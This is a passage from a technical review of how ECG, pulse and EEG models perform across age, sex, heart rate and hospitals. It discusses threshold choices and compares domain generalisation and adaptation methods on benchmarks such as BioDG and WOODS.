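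Heart rate matters more, because the network has fewer intervals in which to detect the irregularity of atrial fibrillation when the heart is slow. A half-minute recording contains 60 beats at 120 beats per minute but only 25 at 50. Normal rhythm also tends to vary more with breathing at slow heart rates, which makes it harder to distinguish from atrial fibrillation. Remifentanil, which most VitalDB patients received, slows the heart, so a rhythm model moved from intensive care to surgery might lose some accuracy even on patients of the same age and sex.

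The large gaps for flutter and ventricular tachycardia rest on very few people. The dataset has 210 patients with flutter, so about 42 should be in the test set, perhaps 18 women and 24 men. Using the approximation above, the gap of 0.09 between the sexes has a 95% range of about −0.07 to 0.25. The gap also reverses for another uncommon rhythm, in which a pacemaker drives the lower chambers, with an AUROC of 0.71 in women and 0.84 in men.

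Ventricular tachycardia is rarer still, with 53 patients in the dataset and about 11 in the test set. The AUROC ranges from 0.42 in patients with severe hypertension, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.92. This range is weak evidence that blood pressure affects the detection of this rhythm, because with four affected patients in a group and a true AUROC of 0.75, chance alone moves the result by up to 0.28 either way.

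Splitting the results by heart rate creates a different problem when rate is part of the label. In a 13-rhythm version of the task, the network had to distinguish normal sinus rhythm from fast and slow sinus rhythm. AUROC for normal sinus rhythm was 0.93 overall, but 0.72 at slow heart rates, 0.86 at ordinary rates and 0.76 at fast rates. Much of the overall score therefore comes from telling fast heart rates from slow ones, which only requires counting beats.

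AUROC for atrial fibrillation also differed by body weight, at 0.98 in obese patients and 0.92 in both normal-weight and overweight patients. Moulaeifard and colleagues point out that obesity can alter arterial stiffness and therefore the pulse. Age could also contribute, since very old patients tend to be thinner, but the researchers did not split the results by age.

They conclude that the gaps seem to reflect differences in each group's waveforms "rather than systematic bias in model behavior". This is plausible for heart rate, but they trained only one network, on everybody, so they can't tell whether more training examples from a group it did poorly on would have helped. If a network trained on many more recordings of slow heart rates still scored 0.88 on them, the signal itself would probably be the limit. It isn't yet clear that there is a gap for the rare rhythms.

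On a pulse dataset from another research group, AUROC for atrial fibrillation was 0.97, even though the recordings last only ten seconds. This is good evidence that the network's accuracy isn't specific to one hospital. However, Moulaeifard and colleagues left out the external recordings with premature beats, which make the pulse irregular and are an obvious source of false alarms. The external AUROC was also calculated for all patients together, so it doesn't show whether the network is also weaker at slow heart rates in this dataset.

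### Heart disease from the ECG

Several ECG models do worse in older patients. Kaur, Hughes and colleagues (2023), in *Race, Sex and Age Disparities in the Performance of ECG Deep Learning*, trained a network at Stanford to predict whether a patient would develop heart failure within five years. They tested it on 160,312 patients, using one ECG from each. AUROC fell from 0.80 in patients under 40 to 0.66 in those over 80, but barely differed by sex (0.78 in women and 0.77 in men). The review *Artificial intelligence bias in the prediction and detection of cardiovascular disease* describes a similar decline in Elias and colleagues' model for heart valve disease, where AUROC was 0.81 in patients aged 18 to 60 and 0.73 in those over 80.

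Harder cases probably explain much of the decline at Stanford. Heart failure developed in 36% of the patients over 80 and 9% of those under 40, and the network's scores for patients who did and didn't develop it overlapped more with age. Kaur and colleagues show the ECG of a patient over 80 with low voltages and flat T waves, both common at that age. The network rated this patient as high risk, but the patient did not develop heart failure.

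Splitting results by one trait can hide a gap that appears only when traits are combined. At Stanford, the network's AUROC for Black patients was 0.78, similar to that for the other groups. But among patients under 40, it was 0.69 for Black patients (95% interval 0.64 to 0.75) and 0.80 to 0.82 for the other groups. Kaur and colleagues tried training a separate network for each racial group, training on equal numbers from each, and adding race, age and sex as inputs. None of these changes removed the disparities. A shortage of Black patients in the training data is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause, although the separate network for Black patients had little training data because they made up only 4% of the cohort.

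There is more direct evidence that the mix of men and women in the training data matters little, at least for one condition. Hsieh, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction demonstrates preserved performance*, trained ECG models on only men or only women to detect a weak left ventricle. Whichever sex the models were trained on, their AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90 for both men and women. The network had already been trained on unlabelled ECGs, which may have made it less dependent on who was in the labelled training set. Some of the researchers work for Carelog.

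Patel, An and Chen (2026), in *Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?*, also found that their models predicted heart failure almost equally well in men and women. They used 187,694 American patients with high blood pressure or a previous heart attack, and measured accuracy by the C-index, which extends AUROC to the order in which patients fall ill. The C-index differed between men and women by less than 0.009 in all three models. It differed between White, Black and Asian patients by 0.028 to 0.055, and was highest in Black patients.

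Patel and colleagues suggest that the models had more comparisons to learn from in Black patients because heart failure was more common among them. This is doubtful, because White patients had a lower rate but were so numerous that they supplied about 15,200 cases, compared with 3,000 from Black patients. The model with the smallest racial gap was less accurate in every group than the best model, so a hospital that chose it for fairness would get worse predictions for all three groups.

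#### Does accuracy fall steadily with age?

*Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that uses one ECG lead, as a smartwatch does. The results by age are less consistent than the steady decline in performance that the paper reports for most categories. Here are the results for three of the five categories, with 95% intervals for the first.

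| Age | Recordings | Weak left ventricle | Enlarged left ventricle | Any structural disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 422 | 0.912 (0.807–0.987) | 0.841 | 0.683 |
| 50–64 | 757 | 0.939 (0.909–0.964) | 0.892 | 0.691 |
| 65–74 | 590 | 0.961 (0.934–0.982) | 0.790 | 0.641 |
| 75 and over | 403 | 0.855 (0.685–0.978) | 0.860 | 0.677 |

Detection of a weak left ventricle improved with age up to 74, and the drop after that could be due to chance. The clearest age difference was for a widened aorta, where AUROC was 0.82 in patients under 50 and between 0.61 and 0.64 in all the older groups. Sex made no difference to detection of a weak left ventricle (AUROC 0.921 in men and 0.920 in women) and little difference to detection of structural disease as a whole (0.708 and 0.697).

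Those last two figures are higher than the score in any single age group. We would expect this if the model's scores partly track age, as in the earlier example of atrial fibrillation on a geriatric ward, because structural disease is more common in older patients. It was present in 34% of recordings from patients under 50 and 66% of those from patients aged 75 and over. The evidence is only suggestive, since the age groups contain about a third fewer recordings than the two sexes.

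In the largest of these datasets, accuracy varied little with age except in the youngest and oldest patients. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis*, trained a network on 900,000 ECGs and tested it on 189,440 later ones, covering 116 types of abnormality. AUROC and specificity were above 90% at every age from 10 to 90. In children under 10, AUROC was 88% and specificity was 78%. In people over 90, specificity was 85%. AUROC was 0.8 percentage points higher in men than in women.

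Huang and colleagues credit their results partly to a pretraining step in which the network predicts each patient's age and sex, which they argue makes its features less dependent on both. That seems doubtful, because a network can predict age only if its features retain information about age. The pretraining might instead help the network interpret the same ECG differently in a child and an adult. They report results by age and sex only for the finished model, so it is unclear whether the pretraining narrowed any gap between groups.

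#### When every group scores well

Equal scores across groups are less reassuring when the test is easy. In *Deep learning algorithm for detection of acute heart failure using standard ECG*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) built four networks at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul and averaged their outputs. The AUROC was 0.997 overall, at least 0.98 in every decade of age from the twenties to the eighties, and identical in men and women.

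The patients with heart failure had a median age of 78, while the comparison group, healthy people who came for a check-up, had a median age of 53. Scores were also high within each decade of age, so although a network could use this age gap as a shortcut, age can't be the main reason for the high scores. A more likely reason is that the study compared very sick hospital patients with people who had normal hearts. Some age groups were also very small. One of the four networks had a sensitivity of 0.667 for people in their twenties, which is consistent with detecting two of three cases.

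Lee and colleagues found differences when they tested the model on emergency patients with acute heart failure from MIMIC-IV and compared them with other patients at the same Boston hospital.

| | Share with heart failure | AUROC | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 50 | 3% | 0.839 | 12% |
| Men under 50 | 6% | 0.882 | 18% |
| Women 50–64 | 17% | 0.835 | 37% |
| Men 50–64 | 25% | 0.842 | 61% |
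| Women 65 and over | 62% | 0.774 | 81% |
| Men 65 and over | 69% | 0.819 | 87% |

The model has its lowest AUROC in older women, yet its alarms are correct far more often in them than in younger women because heart failure is so common at that age. The model therefore appears to work best in older patients when judged by its alarms, but worst in them when judged by AUROC. Patients aged 65 and over account for 79% of the heart failure cases, and the model's AUROC among them is lower than the overall figure of 0.842.

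*Postdevelopment Performance and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiogram* reports an overall AUROC of 0.84 for a cardiac amyloidosis model, with 0.85 in men and 0.83 in women. The estimate for Hispanic patients, a smaller group, is too imprecise to support reviewers' description of the model as worse in them. The AUROC in that group was 0.66, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.90, which includes the overall score. The study also had only one affected man under 30 and one in his thirties, too few to assess accuracy in either age group.

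### Brain signals at both ends of life

Sleep-staging accuracy in the *WOODS* benchmark varied only modestly with age when the training data covered all ages. Age is a bigger problem for monitoring the depth of anaesthesia, because it changes the rhythms that indicate unconsciousness. Under propofol, most adults have a strong alpha rhythm over the front of the head. This rhythm is missing in the first months of life and weaker in old age. A model trained mainly on middle-aged adults could therefore misjudge how deeply an infant or an old person is anaesthetised, and the errors in infants would barely affect a score averaged over all surgical patients.

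### One threshold for everyone

A device raises an alarm when the model's score passes a threshold. Two groups with the same AUROC can have very different error rates at that threshold if the model gives one group consistently higher scores.

The FDA cleared the Apple Watch's hypertension notification in September 2025 (FDA, 2025). The watch records a minute of pulse signal about every two hours while the wearer sits still. A deep network, trained on unlabelled recordings, turns each minute of signal into a set of features, and simpler models convert these to a risk score. If the average score over 30 days exceeds a fixed threshold, the watch alerts the wearer, but it does not estimate their blood pressure.

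Apple (2025) tested the feature on people with no diagnosis of hypertension, who measured their blood pressure at home with a cuff. The 1,863 participants with enough data received alerts as follows.

| Average home pressure, mmHg | Participants | Share alerted |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (under 120/80) | 970 | 4.7% |
| Elevated (systolic 120–129) | 308 | 17.2% |
| Stage 1 hypertension (from 130 or 80) | 304 | 29.6% |
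| Stage 2 hypertension (from 135 or 85) | 281 | 53.7% |

Overall sensitivity was 41.2% and specificity 92.3%, but both depend on who takes part. If three quarters of the hypertensive participants had been at stage 2, instead of just under half, the same watch would have had a sensitivity of about 48%.

*Review Summary* (2026), from Japan's medical device regulator, PMDA, gives results by age and sex. After adjustment for blood pressure, weight, sex and race, sensitivity in people under 60 was 0.68 times that in older people (95% interval 0.55 to 0.84), and specificity was 1.09 times as high (1.04 to 1.15). Women's sensitivity was 0.93 times men's (0.77 to 1.12), so there is no clear difference by sex, but a moderate one remains possible.

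These ratios don't necessarily mean that the feature works better at one age. A rough calculation, which is in neither document, treats them as plain ratios and assumes that a third of the hypertensive participants and a fifth of the others were 60 or over.

| | Under 60 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 36% | 52% |
| Specificity | 94% | 86% |
| False alarms per 100 people without hypertension | 6 | 14 |
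| Implied AUROC | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The last row assumes bell-shaped scores. On these figures, the watch ranks people about equally well in both age groups, but older people get higher scores at the same blood pressure, so they receive more alerts whether or not they have hypertension. We would expect this, because age and blood pressure affect the pulse in similar ways. Apple suggests that older users may have more advanced disease or higher-risk blood vessels. If so, some of the false alarms could point to a real risk other than hypertension.

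A separate threshold for each age group would even out alert rates between the groups. Lowering the threshold for younger people would catch more of their hypertension but cause more false alarms, and the model's ranking of patients would stay the same. Kaur and colleagues used thresholds specific to race, age and sex for heart failure and got substantially better F1 scores. Part of such a gain is automatic if the thresholds are chosen and tested on the same patients, because the best threshold for a group can't score lower on those patients than a shared one.

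The best threshold can also differ between cohorts. Shaulian and colleagues describe a model for detecting a weak left ventricle that had low sensitivity at its original threshold when other researchers applied it to a general population. Its overall performance was also lower, but a new threshold can restore sensitivity without retraining if the hospital accepts more false alarms.

The probability that a person who gets an alert has hypertension also depends on how common undiagnosed hypertension is among people like them. A team from the universities of Pennsylvania and Utah applied Apple's results to US population statistics and found that about 69% of people who get an alert would have hypertension, MedTech Dive reports. According to the University of Utah's *Can smartwatches guard against hypertension*, an alert raises the probability of hypertension from 36% to 75% in non-Hispanic Black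 adults and from 24% to 63% in Hispanic adults.

Both pairs of figures fit a single sensitivity and specificity for everyone, so the difference between the groups comes from how common hypertension is, not the watch's accuracy. The age results suggest that the share of correct alerts is somewhat lower among older users than this implies. If half of older users have undiagnosed hypertension, the overall figures imply that 84% of alerts are correct, while the rough estimates for people aged 60 and over imply 79%.

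## Trials of methods that train without data from the new patients

A hospital that installs a model often has no labelled recordings of its own to adjust it with. Domain generalisation methods are meant to prepare the model for new patients by changing how developers train it on the cohorts they already have. Researchers designed most of these methods for photographs and later adapted them to ECG and EEG.

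### How the methods change training

Ordinary training (ERM) minimises the average error over all recordings. If $R_d(f)$ is the error of network $f$ on cohort $d$, and $p_d$ is that cohort's share of the training data, the quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_d p_d\,R_d(f)$$

A good average can hide a bad result in one cohort. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives the example of two models, one with an error of 0.3 in every domain and the other with no error in half the domains and 0.5 in the rest. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) selects the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25.

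Worst-group training, or group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), picks the first. It solves

$$\min_f \max_{\lambda} \sum_d \lambda_d\,R_d(f)$$

where the weights $\lambda_d$ are at least 0 and add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the largest error, as *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains, so training concentrates on whichever group is doing worst. The groups can be hospitals or age bands. The method assumes that the new cohort is a mixture of the groups in training, in unknown proportions.

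Group DRO doesn't directly control the error in unlisted groups, such as older women with severe hypertension when the listed groups are hospitals. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) shows that for some omitted group, the method either doesn't improve on ERM or allows a solution with a higher error. It also doesn't distinguish groups the model has neglected from groups that are harder to predict. In PulseDB, it would put most of its weight on the intensive-care patients, whose error is higher partly because their blood pressures vary more.

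Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features that support the same best classifier in every cohort. The usual version adds a penalty to each cohort's error,

$$\sum_d \left[ R_d(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial R_d(w f)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

where $w$ multiplies all the network's scores and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is zero when making every score more or less confident would not reduce that cohort's error. Suppose signs of old age predict atrial fibrillation well in one hospital and poorly in another. A network that relies on them will be too cautious in the first and too confident in the second, and will pay the penalty in both. IRM is therefore aimed at concept shift in the shortcuts, and assumes that the relation between the right features and the diagnosis stays fixed. It can't detect a shortcut that works equally well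 in all the training cohorts.

Correlation alignment (CORAL) instead makes the features themselves look alike across cohorts. For two cohorts it adds

$$\frac{\lambda}{4k^2}\,\lVert C_1 - C_2 \rVert_F^2$$

where $k$ is the number of features, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are tables of how the features vary together in each cohort, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. A close relative, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the whole distributions of features.

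Adversarial training has the same aim but uses a second network, $D$, which tries to guess from the features which cohort a recording came from. The main network learns to make the diagnosis while spoiling that guess:

$$\min_f \max_D \; \sum_d p_d\,R_d(f) - \lambda\,L(D)$$

Here $L(D)$ is the error of the second network. CORAL and adversarial training both assume a covariate shift that can be removed, such as when a monitor's filter changes the waveform but the mix of diagnoses stays the same.

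At each training step, self-challenging (RSC) sets to zero the features $z_i$ that most raise the score for the correct answer (the top third, say) and trains the network using the rest. It adds no penalty to the loss and needs no cohort labels. The method assumes that the strongest features in training are the least likely to transfer. That may be true of a hospital's filter settings, but it is false for the irregular beats of atrial fibrillation, which are a strong feature everywhere.

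### When disease is commoner in one cohort

Making features independent of the cohort forces a classifier to make errors when the disease is more common in one cohort than in another. In the earlier example, 20% of patients in a cardiology ward and 2% of patients in a clinic have atrial fibrillation. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both places, any classifier that uses them flags the same share $q$ of patients in both. At least $|q - 20\%|$ of the ward's patients and $|q - 2\%|$ of the clinic's are then misclassified, so the two error rates add up to at least 18 percentage points for any $q$. The classifier in the earlier example had error rates of 3.2% and 2.1%, or 5.3 points in total. Alignment more than triples that total because the signs of atrial fibrillation also help identify a patient's cohort, so training removes them.

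Fully aligned features would also give VitalDB and MIMIC patients the same average estimate of systolic pressure, although the true averages differ by 7.7 mmHg. IRM has a milder version of this problem. An ambiguous ECG means a lower probability of disease in the clinic than on the ward, so no single classifier can be best calibrated for both.

Lu, Hu and Chen (2026), in *SleepBand*, set out the trade-off with a standard bound on the error in a new cohort:

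$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} \le \epsilon_{\text{train}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \lambda^*$$

The term $d$ measures how far apart the two cohorts' features are, and $\lambda^*$ is the smallest combined error that any one classifier could have on both. Alignment reduces $d$ but can increase $\lambda^*$. Lu and colleagues compared five sleep datasets and found that the mix of sleep stages varied considerably, so they abandoned alignment. Their network's first layer contains only filters tuned to narrow frequency bands, which suit known sleep rhythms such as slow waves. Each filter has a centre frequency and a width instead of dozens of free weights, so the network is less able to fit a dataset's noise. During training, they also randomly change the strength of whole bands. They report the best results among methods that train on a single dataset. The datasets differ in electrode position as well as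 in people, so we can't attribute the gain to better handling of age.

### Six ECG and three EEG datasets

BioDG, a benchmark that Ballas and Diou published in 2023, was an early attempt to test these algorithms on signals from separate hospitals. Its ECG part has 37,749 recordings and 24 diagnoses. The networks were trained on two Chinese and two German datasets (the source) and tested on recordings from Georgia in the United States and from St Petersburg (the target). A fifth of the source recordings formed the in-distribution test set.

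In the EEG part, volunteers in China, France and Germany watched film clips, and the networks used ten seconds of signal to predict whether the clip was meant to cause a negative, neutral or positive emotion. Each country was the target once.

Ballas and Diou also built a network that classifies signals using the outputs of up to 15 layers, whereas a standard network uses only the last layer's output. A small branch attached to each of these layers compresses and averages its output, then passes it to the final classifier. They expected that simple wave shapes from early layers might work better at a new hospital than the complicated combinations in the last layer.

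The ECG scores below are F1 averaged over all 24 diagnoses, and the EEG scores are accuracy averaged over the three splits. (The paper's summary rows for its two sizes of ECG network are swapped. The table follows the scores for individual diagnoses.)

| | ECG, larger network: source | Target | ECG, smaller network: source | Target | EEG: source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 31.1 | 19.5 | 24.2 | 14.6 | 73.6 | 54.7 |
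| IRM | 6.8 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 72.0 | 54.8 |
| CORAL | 28.4 | 19.8 | 20.3 | 12.6 | 73.4 | 55.1 |
| MMD | 28.5 | 20.3 | 16.9 | 10.8 | 73.9 | 55.3 |
| RSC | 12.8 | 9.3 | 22.1 | 7.4 | 72.8 | 52.3 |
| Multi-layer network | 40.4 | 22.8 | 38.5 | 22.4 | 76.4 | 59.0 |

When models trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM) are tested on new patients, their ECG score falls by over a third and their EEG accuracy by 19 points. None of the four borrowed algorithms beats ERM on these patients by even one point, and all four do worse than ERM with the smaller ECG network.

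IRM's training on ECG appears to have failed, so its result is probably not a fair test of the method. For every diagnosis in the source data, IRM scored the same in both networks, and only five diagnoses scored above zero. This would happen if both networks gave every patient the same five diagnoses. Ballas and Diou took each algorithm's settings from its original paper instead of tuning them for ECG. They also class IRM and CORAL as methods that need no knowledge of the separate cohorts. Both methods normally use a penalty that compares at least two cohorts, so it is unclear what the penalties compared here.

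A network that answers yes for everyone has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of recordings with the diagnosis, so $p$ can be calculated from its score. Several networks scored exactly 80.94 for normal sinus rhythm in the source and 31.56 in the target, which implies that 68% of source recordings carry that label but only 19% of target recordings do. A difference this large probably comes partly from how hospitals write their diagnoses. Whatever its cause, this is the kind of label shift that makes alignment harmful.

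The multi-layer network has the best target score in every column, but it isn't clearly more robust. It loses 44% of its ECG score between source and target, against 37% for ERM with the same larger backbone. It does better on the target because it starts with a higher source score and keeps part of that lead. The drops may also overstate how badly all the methods transfer, because the target may have no recordings of pacemaker rhythm. Every network scored zero for that diagnosis in the target, after scores of up to 92 in the source. If the recordings are missing, they account for 3.7 of the 11.6 points that ERM lost.

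The multi-layer design's advantage over a plain network also differs between versions of the test. *A Domain Generalization Approach for Out-Of-Distribution 12-lead ECG Classification* (Ballas and Diou, 2022) used the same split of hospitals and reported an F1 score of 0.91 for atrial fibrillation with the design and 0.80 without it. In the 2023 benchmark, both scored 0.64. Neither paper reports the patients' ages or sexes, so BioDG measures the combined effect of new patients, machines and labelling habits.

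### New age groups and new machines

The *WOODS* benchmarks are more useful for this question, because one leaves an age group out of training and another leaves out a recording machine. The table shows how accurately networks classified sleep stages in recordings from the omitted age group or machine, according to Gagnon-Audet and colleagues.

| | New age group | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.3% | 62.8% |
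| IRM | 62.7% | 58.7% |
| Group DRO | 65.2% | 62.0% |
| CAD (removes domain information) | 66.1% | 62.2% |
| Conditional CAD (removes it within each sleep stage) | 66.1% | 62.6% |
| IB-ERM (limits the spread of the features) | 69.5% | 63.2% |
| Spectral decoupling (limits the size of the scores) | 69.8% | 60.8% |

Two further algorithms, VREx and Transfer, did worse than IRM on both splits.

All six algorithms that compare or separate the domains score below ERM on both splits. Only IB-ERM and spectral decoupling beat ERM on new age groups. They don't compare domains but restrict the network in general, which usually reduces overfitting. Spectral decoupling's gain of 2.5 points is probably real, since the standard errors are 0.8 and 0.5, though it is the best result among eight algorithms. It loses 2 points on new machines, where IB-ERM gains only 0.4.

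Deep sleep is much rarer in the oldest group than in the youngest, which violates the assumptions of most of these methods. If features had the same distribution in both groups, a model using them would predict deep sleep equally often in both, which would be wrong for at least one. This difference in how common each sleep stage is, called label shift, could plausibly explain the poor results, although Gagnon-Audet and colleagues didn't test it.

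The strength of the penalty is also hard to choose. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues made artificial signals with two peaks in their spectrum. The high-frequency peak matched the label 75% of the time in every domain. The low-frequency peak matched it 80% or 90% of the time in the training domains but only 10% in the test domain. When they chose each algorithm's settings by its accuracy on the training domains, every algorithm scored about 10% on the test domain, far below the 50% expected from guessing. When they chose by accuracy on the test domain, VREx reached 64% and IRM 59%, while ERM reached only 12%. IRM can therefore learn to rely less on the low-frequency shortcut, but a developer who sees only the training hospitals has no reason to pick the right setting, because the shortcut predicts the label better there. In the real sleep data, IRM scored about 4 points below ERM on both splits,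 even when the settings were chosen with some access to test results.

### Intensive care on three continents

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026) tested a different penalty on 400,000 patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. The models use hourly vital signs, laboratory values and treatments, not raw waveforms. They forecast creatinine (a marker of kidney function), lactate (which rises when tissues lack oxygen), kidney injury and circulatory failure.

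Anchor regression penalises a model for being wrong on average in any one database. With $\bar r_e$ as the mean error in database $e$ and $n_e$ as its number of samples, it minimises

$$\sum_e \left[ \sum_{i \in e} (y_i - \hat y_i)^2 + (\gamma - 1)\, n_e\, \bar r_e^{\,2} \right]$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ sacrifices some overall accuracy to avoid estimates that are consistently too high in one hospital and too low in another. Blood pressure models have the same fault when their estimates are pulled towards the training average. The theory assumes that a new hospital differs from the training hospitals in the same directions as they differ from each other, but more strongly. Its guarantee covers linear models. Londschien and colleagues extended the method to boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, but without that guarantee.

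For creatinine, the best $\gamma$ reduced the boosted trees' squared error by about 1% in four databases and about 3% in a Chinese children's hospital. These percentages are small, but in some databases a model trained only on local data would need about twice as many patients to match the improved model as to match the ordinary one. However, $\gamma$ was hard to choose. Testing on each training database in turn usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the most unusual hospitals, so a real user would get smaller gains than the best $\gamma$ gives.

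The children's hospital is the clearest case of an age difference, since five of the six main training databases exclude children. However, the hospital is also in a country that contributed no training data, and its staff rarely recorded blood pressure, so the results there can't be attributed to age alone. The transferred model performed poorly at the hospital, and a model trained on fewer than 100 of the hospital's own patients forecast creatinine just as well.

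### Pretraining for invariance

Two projects from 2026 try to build robustness in before the network sees any diagnosis. Huang and colleagues, whose accuracy by age and sex came up earlier, train an ECG network to restore hidden stretches of signal and to predict $m$ attributes $t_i$ of the patient and the recording, including age, sex and heart rate. The second task adds

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(t_i - \hat t_i)^2$$

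to the loss. An adversarial method would subtract such a term, so this pretraining keeps information about age and sex where adversarial training would remove it.

Only one of the two outside tests used no labels from the new patients. On 1,385 unusual ECGs from another Shanghai hospital, the pretrained network had an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.773 for the same type of network trained from scratch. On rare abnormalities at the original hospital, the figures were 0.947 and 0.858. Pretraining raised AUROC by about the same amount at both hospitals, so it did not reduce the drop between them. The other test trained the final layer on labels from German patients, who were five years older on average. AUROC there was 0.896 with pretraining and 0.858 without. Because pretraining combined several tasks, neither test isolates the effect of predicting age and sex.

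*Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis* (Dou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used about 11,000 hours of EEG from 14,987 patients at Temple University. Its network, INCEPT, learns similar features for different views of the same recording, such as long and short excerpts with different parts hidden. This is invariance within a person, but Dou and colleagues deliberately keep the features that distinguish one person from another.

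Dou and colleagues pretrained three copies of the network on the same data. One only filled in hidden signal, one only matched views, and one did both. Matching views scored on average 15.5% higher, in relative terms, than filling in signal, and doing both scored 19.4% higher. The gain in accuracy from doing both was 22% for emotions in Chinese volunteers with a mean age of 23 and 25% for dementia in Greek patients in their sixties, but 8% for sleep stages in Portuguese patients whose mean age, about 51, is close to that of the pretraining patients. This is weak evidence that matching views helps most when ages differ most, because the tasks have little in common and a fourth, on depression, had almost no room for improvement. The researchers also trained on labelled data from every new dataset, so the results measure how easily the network adapts, not how it performs in an unfamiliar hospital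 without such data.

### Better algorithms or better data

No algorithm in these trials consistently beats ERM. Londschien and colleagues cite three earlier large comparisons, two of them on medical records, that also found mixed or negative results. Some papers report clear wins, but often on an easier test. For example, *MEASURE* (2025), a method for sleep staging, did better than IRM and other alternatives in cross-validation within each of two datasets, so it was tested on new people from the same dataset it was trained on. Ballas and Diou criticize most earlier work on biosignals for testing this way.

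Dissanayake, Fernando and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Generalization in Biosignal Classification*, trained a network to recognise which of six known heart-sound databases a new recording most resembles, then gave more weight to the classifiers trained on those databases. This method uses the differences between databases, whereas alignment tries to remove them. Accuracy rose by 7.7% on average in four databases not used in training, which included recordings from fetuses and animals. The comparison was with an earlier method for combining classifiers, so it doesn't show whether the approach beats ordinary training on pooled data (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM).

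The *WOODS* results allow a rough comparison between changing the algorithm and changing the data. Adding the missing age group to training raised accuracy by 5.2 points with plain ERM, about twice the gain from the best algorithm. Adding the missing machine raised it by 12.3 points, compared with 0.4 from the best algorithm. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of adding data, for reasons given earlier, and a developer may not have recordings from the missing group. Age is easier to plan for than new machines, though, because a developer who expects patients over 80 can recruit some at any hospital but can't collect recordings from a machine that doesn't exist yet.

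Training on more data also helps, though with diminishing returns. Londschien and colleagues cite earlier work, by a team that included some of them, which found that four times as much outside data gives about the same improvement as twice as much local data. For sleep staging, *SLEEPYLAND* (2025) reports that a usually strong network trained on a single large American study failed entirely on other datasets when given only EEG. It concludes that generalisation depends on larger and more diverse training sets.

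Adding training data can worsen performance, as it did on most outside datasets when Moulaeifard and colleagues added MIMIC patients to the VitalDB ones. Mixing hospitals within a pretraining batch can also worsen it. Testing on held-out patients from the training hospitals would not have revealed either problem. A developer choosing between training sets should therefore test each one on a hospital left out of training, with results split by age, sex and blood pressure, before working on a special loss function.

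## Trials of methods that use data from the new patients

A hospital that adopts a model usually has some information about its own patients, such as their typical blood pressures, thousands of unlabelled recordings, or labels it could collect for a few dozen of those recordings. Some domain adaptation methods need only the distribution of labels in the new cohort, while others need reference measurements from every patient.

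### Weighting the training data by blood pressure

Moulaeifard and colleagues tested importance weighting, which retrains the network so that an example counts more if its blood pressure is common in the new cohort. They sorted pressures into bins. If $h_{\text{train},i}$ is the share of training examples in bin $i$ and $h_{\text{new},i}$ is the share in the new cohort, every training example in that bin gets the weight

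$$w_i = \max\left(1,\; \frac{h_{\text{new},i}}{h_{\text{train},i}}\right)$$

Suppose the training data come from VitalDB, the new patients come from Sensors, and pressures in both follow bell curves. Systolic pressures of 150 to 160 mmHg make up 2.5% of VitalDB and 11.7% of Sensors, so training examples in that range get a weight of 4.7. Pressures of 100 to 110 mmHg make up 17.9% of VitalDB and 7.4% of Sensors, a ratio of 0.41, which the floor raises to a weight of 1. The floor keeps ordinary pressures from losing influence in training but leaves the correction incomplete. The weighted training average is about 126 mmHg, just over halfway from VitalDB's average of 115.6 to the Sensors average of 134.4.

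On the four outside datasets, weighting improved 40 of 72 results, counting systolic and diastolic pressure separately. The mean error fell by 2.66 mmHg for systolic pressure and 0.86 mmHg for diastolic pressure. The next table splits the 36 systolic results by training source.

| Trained on | Results improved | Largest gain, mmHg | Largest loss, mmHg | Mean change in error, mmHg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
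| VitalDB | 6 of 12 | 9.6 | 3.1 | −1.3 |
| MIMIC | 10 of 12 | 23.3 | 10.1 | −10.3 |
| Both | 5 of 12 | 6.3 | 13.4 | +3.7 |

The overall gain comes from the MIMIC-trained networks, which started with errors of up to 45 mmHg and so had the most room to improve. In the other 24 results, weighting raised the error by 1.2 mmHg on average.

Matching the blood pressures can't be the whole reason for the MIMIC networks' gains either. The largest gain was on UCI, where mean SBP is only about 8 mmHg higher than in the MIMIC half of PulseDB. The pull of predictions towards the training average could hardly add more than 8 mmHg to the error, yet weighting cut the error by 23 mmHg. Weighting may have changed how the network responds to differences in signal processing, which would also fit the erratic increases in error on other tests. On PPGBP, for example, one MIMIC network's error rose by 10 mmHg to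 45.75 mmHg.

The VitalDB network's result on Sensors is more surprising, because weighting raised the error from 18.45 to 20.07 mmHg. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, uses the earlier formula for the pull towards the average and predicts a drop from about 18 mmHg to about 15. The error may have risen because a few examples carry very large weights. In the bell-curve example, a VitalDB segment with an SBP of 170 to 180 counts about 20 times as much as an ordinary one. Such segments probably come from a small number of patients, and the network may learn those patients' peculiarities. The rise may also be due to chance in training, since networks trained on the same VitalDB patients have differed by several mmHg on the outside datasets.

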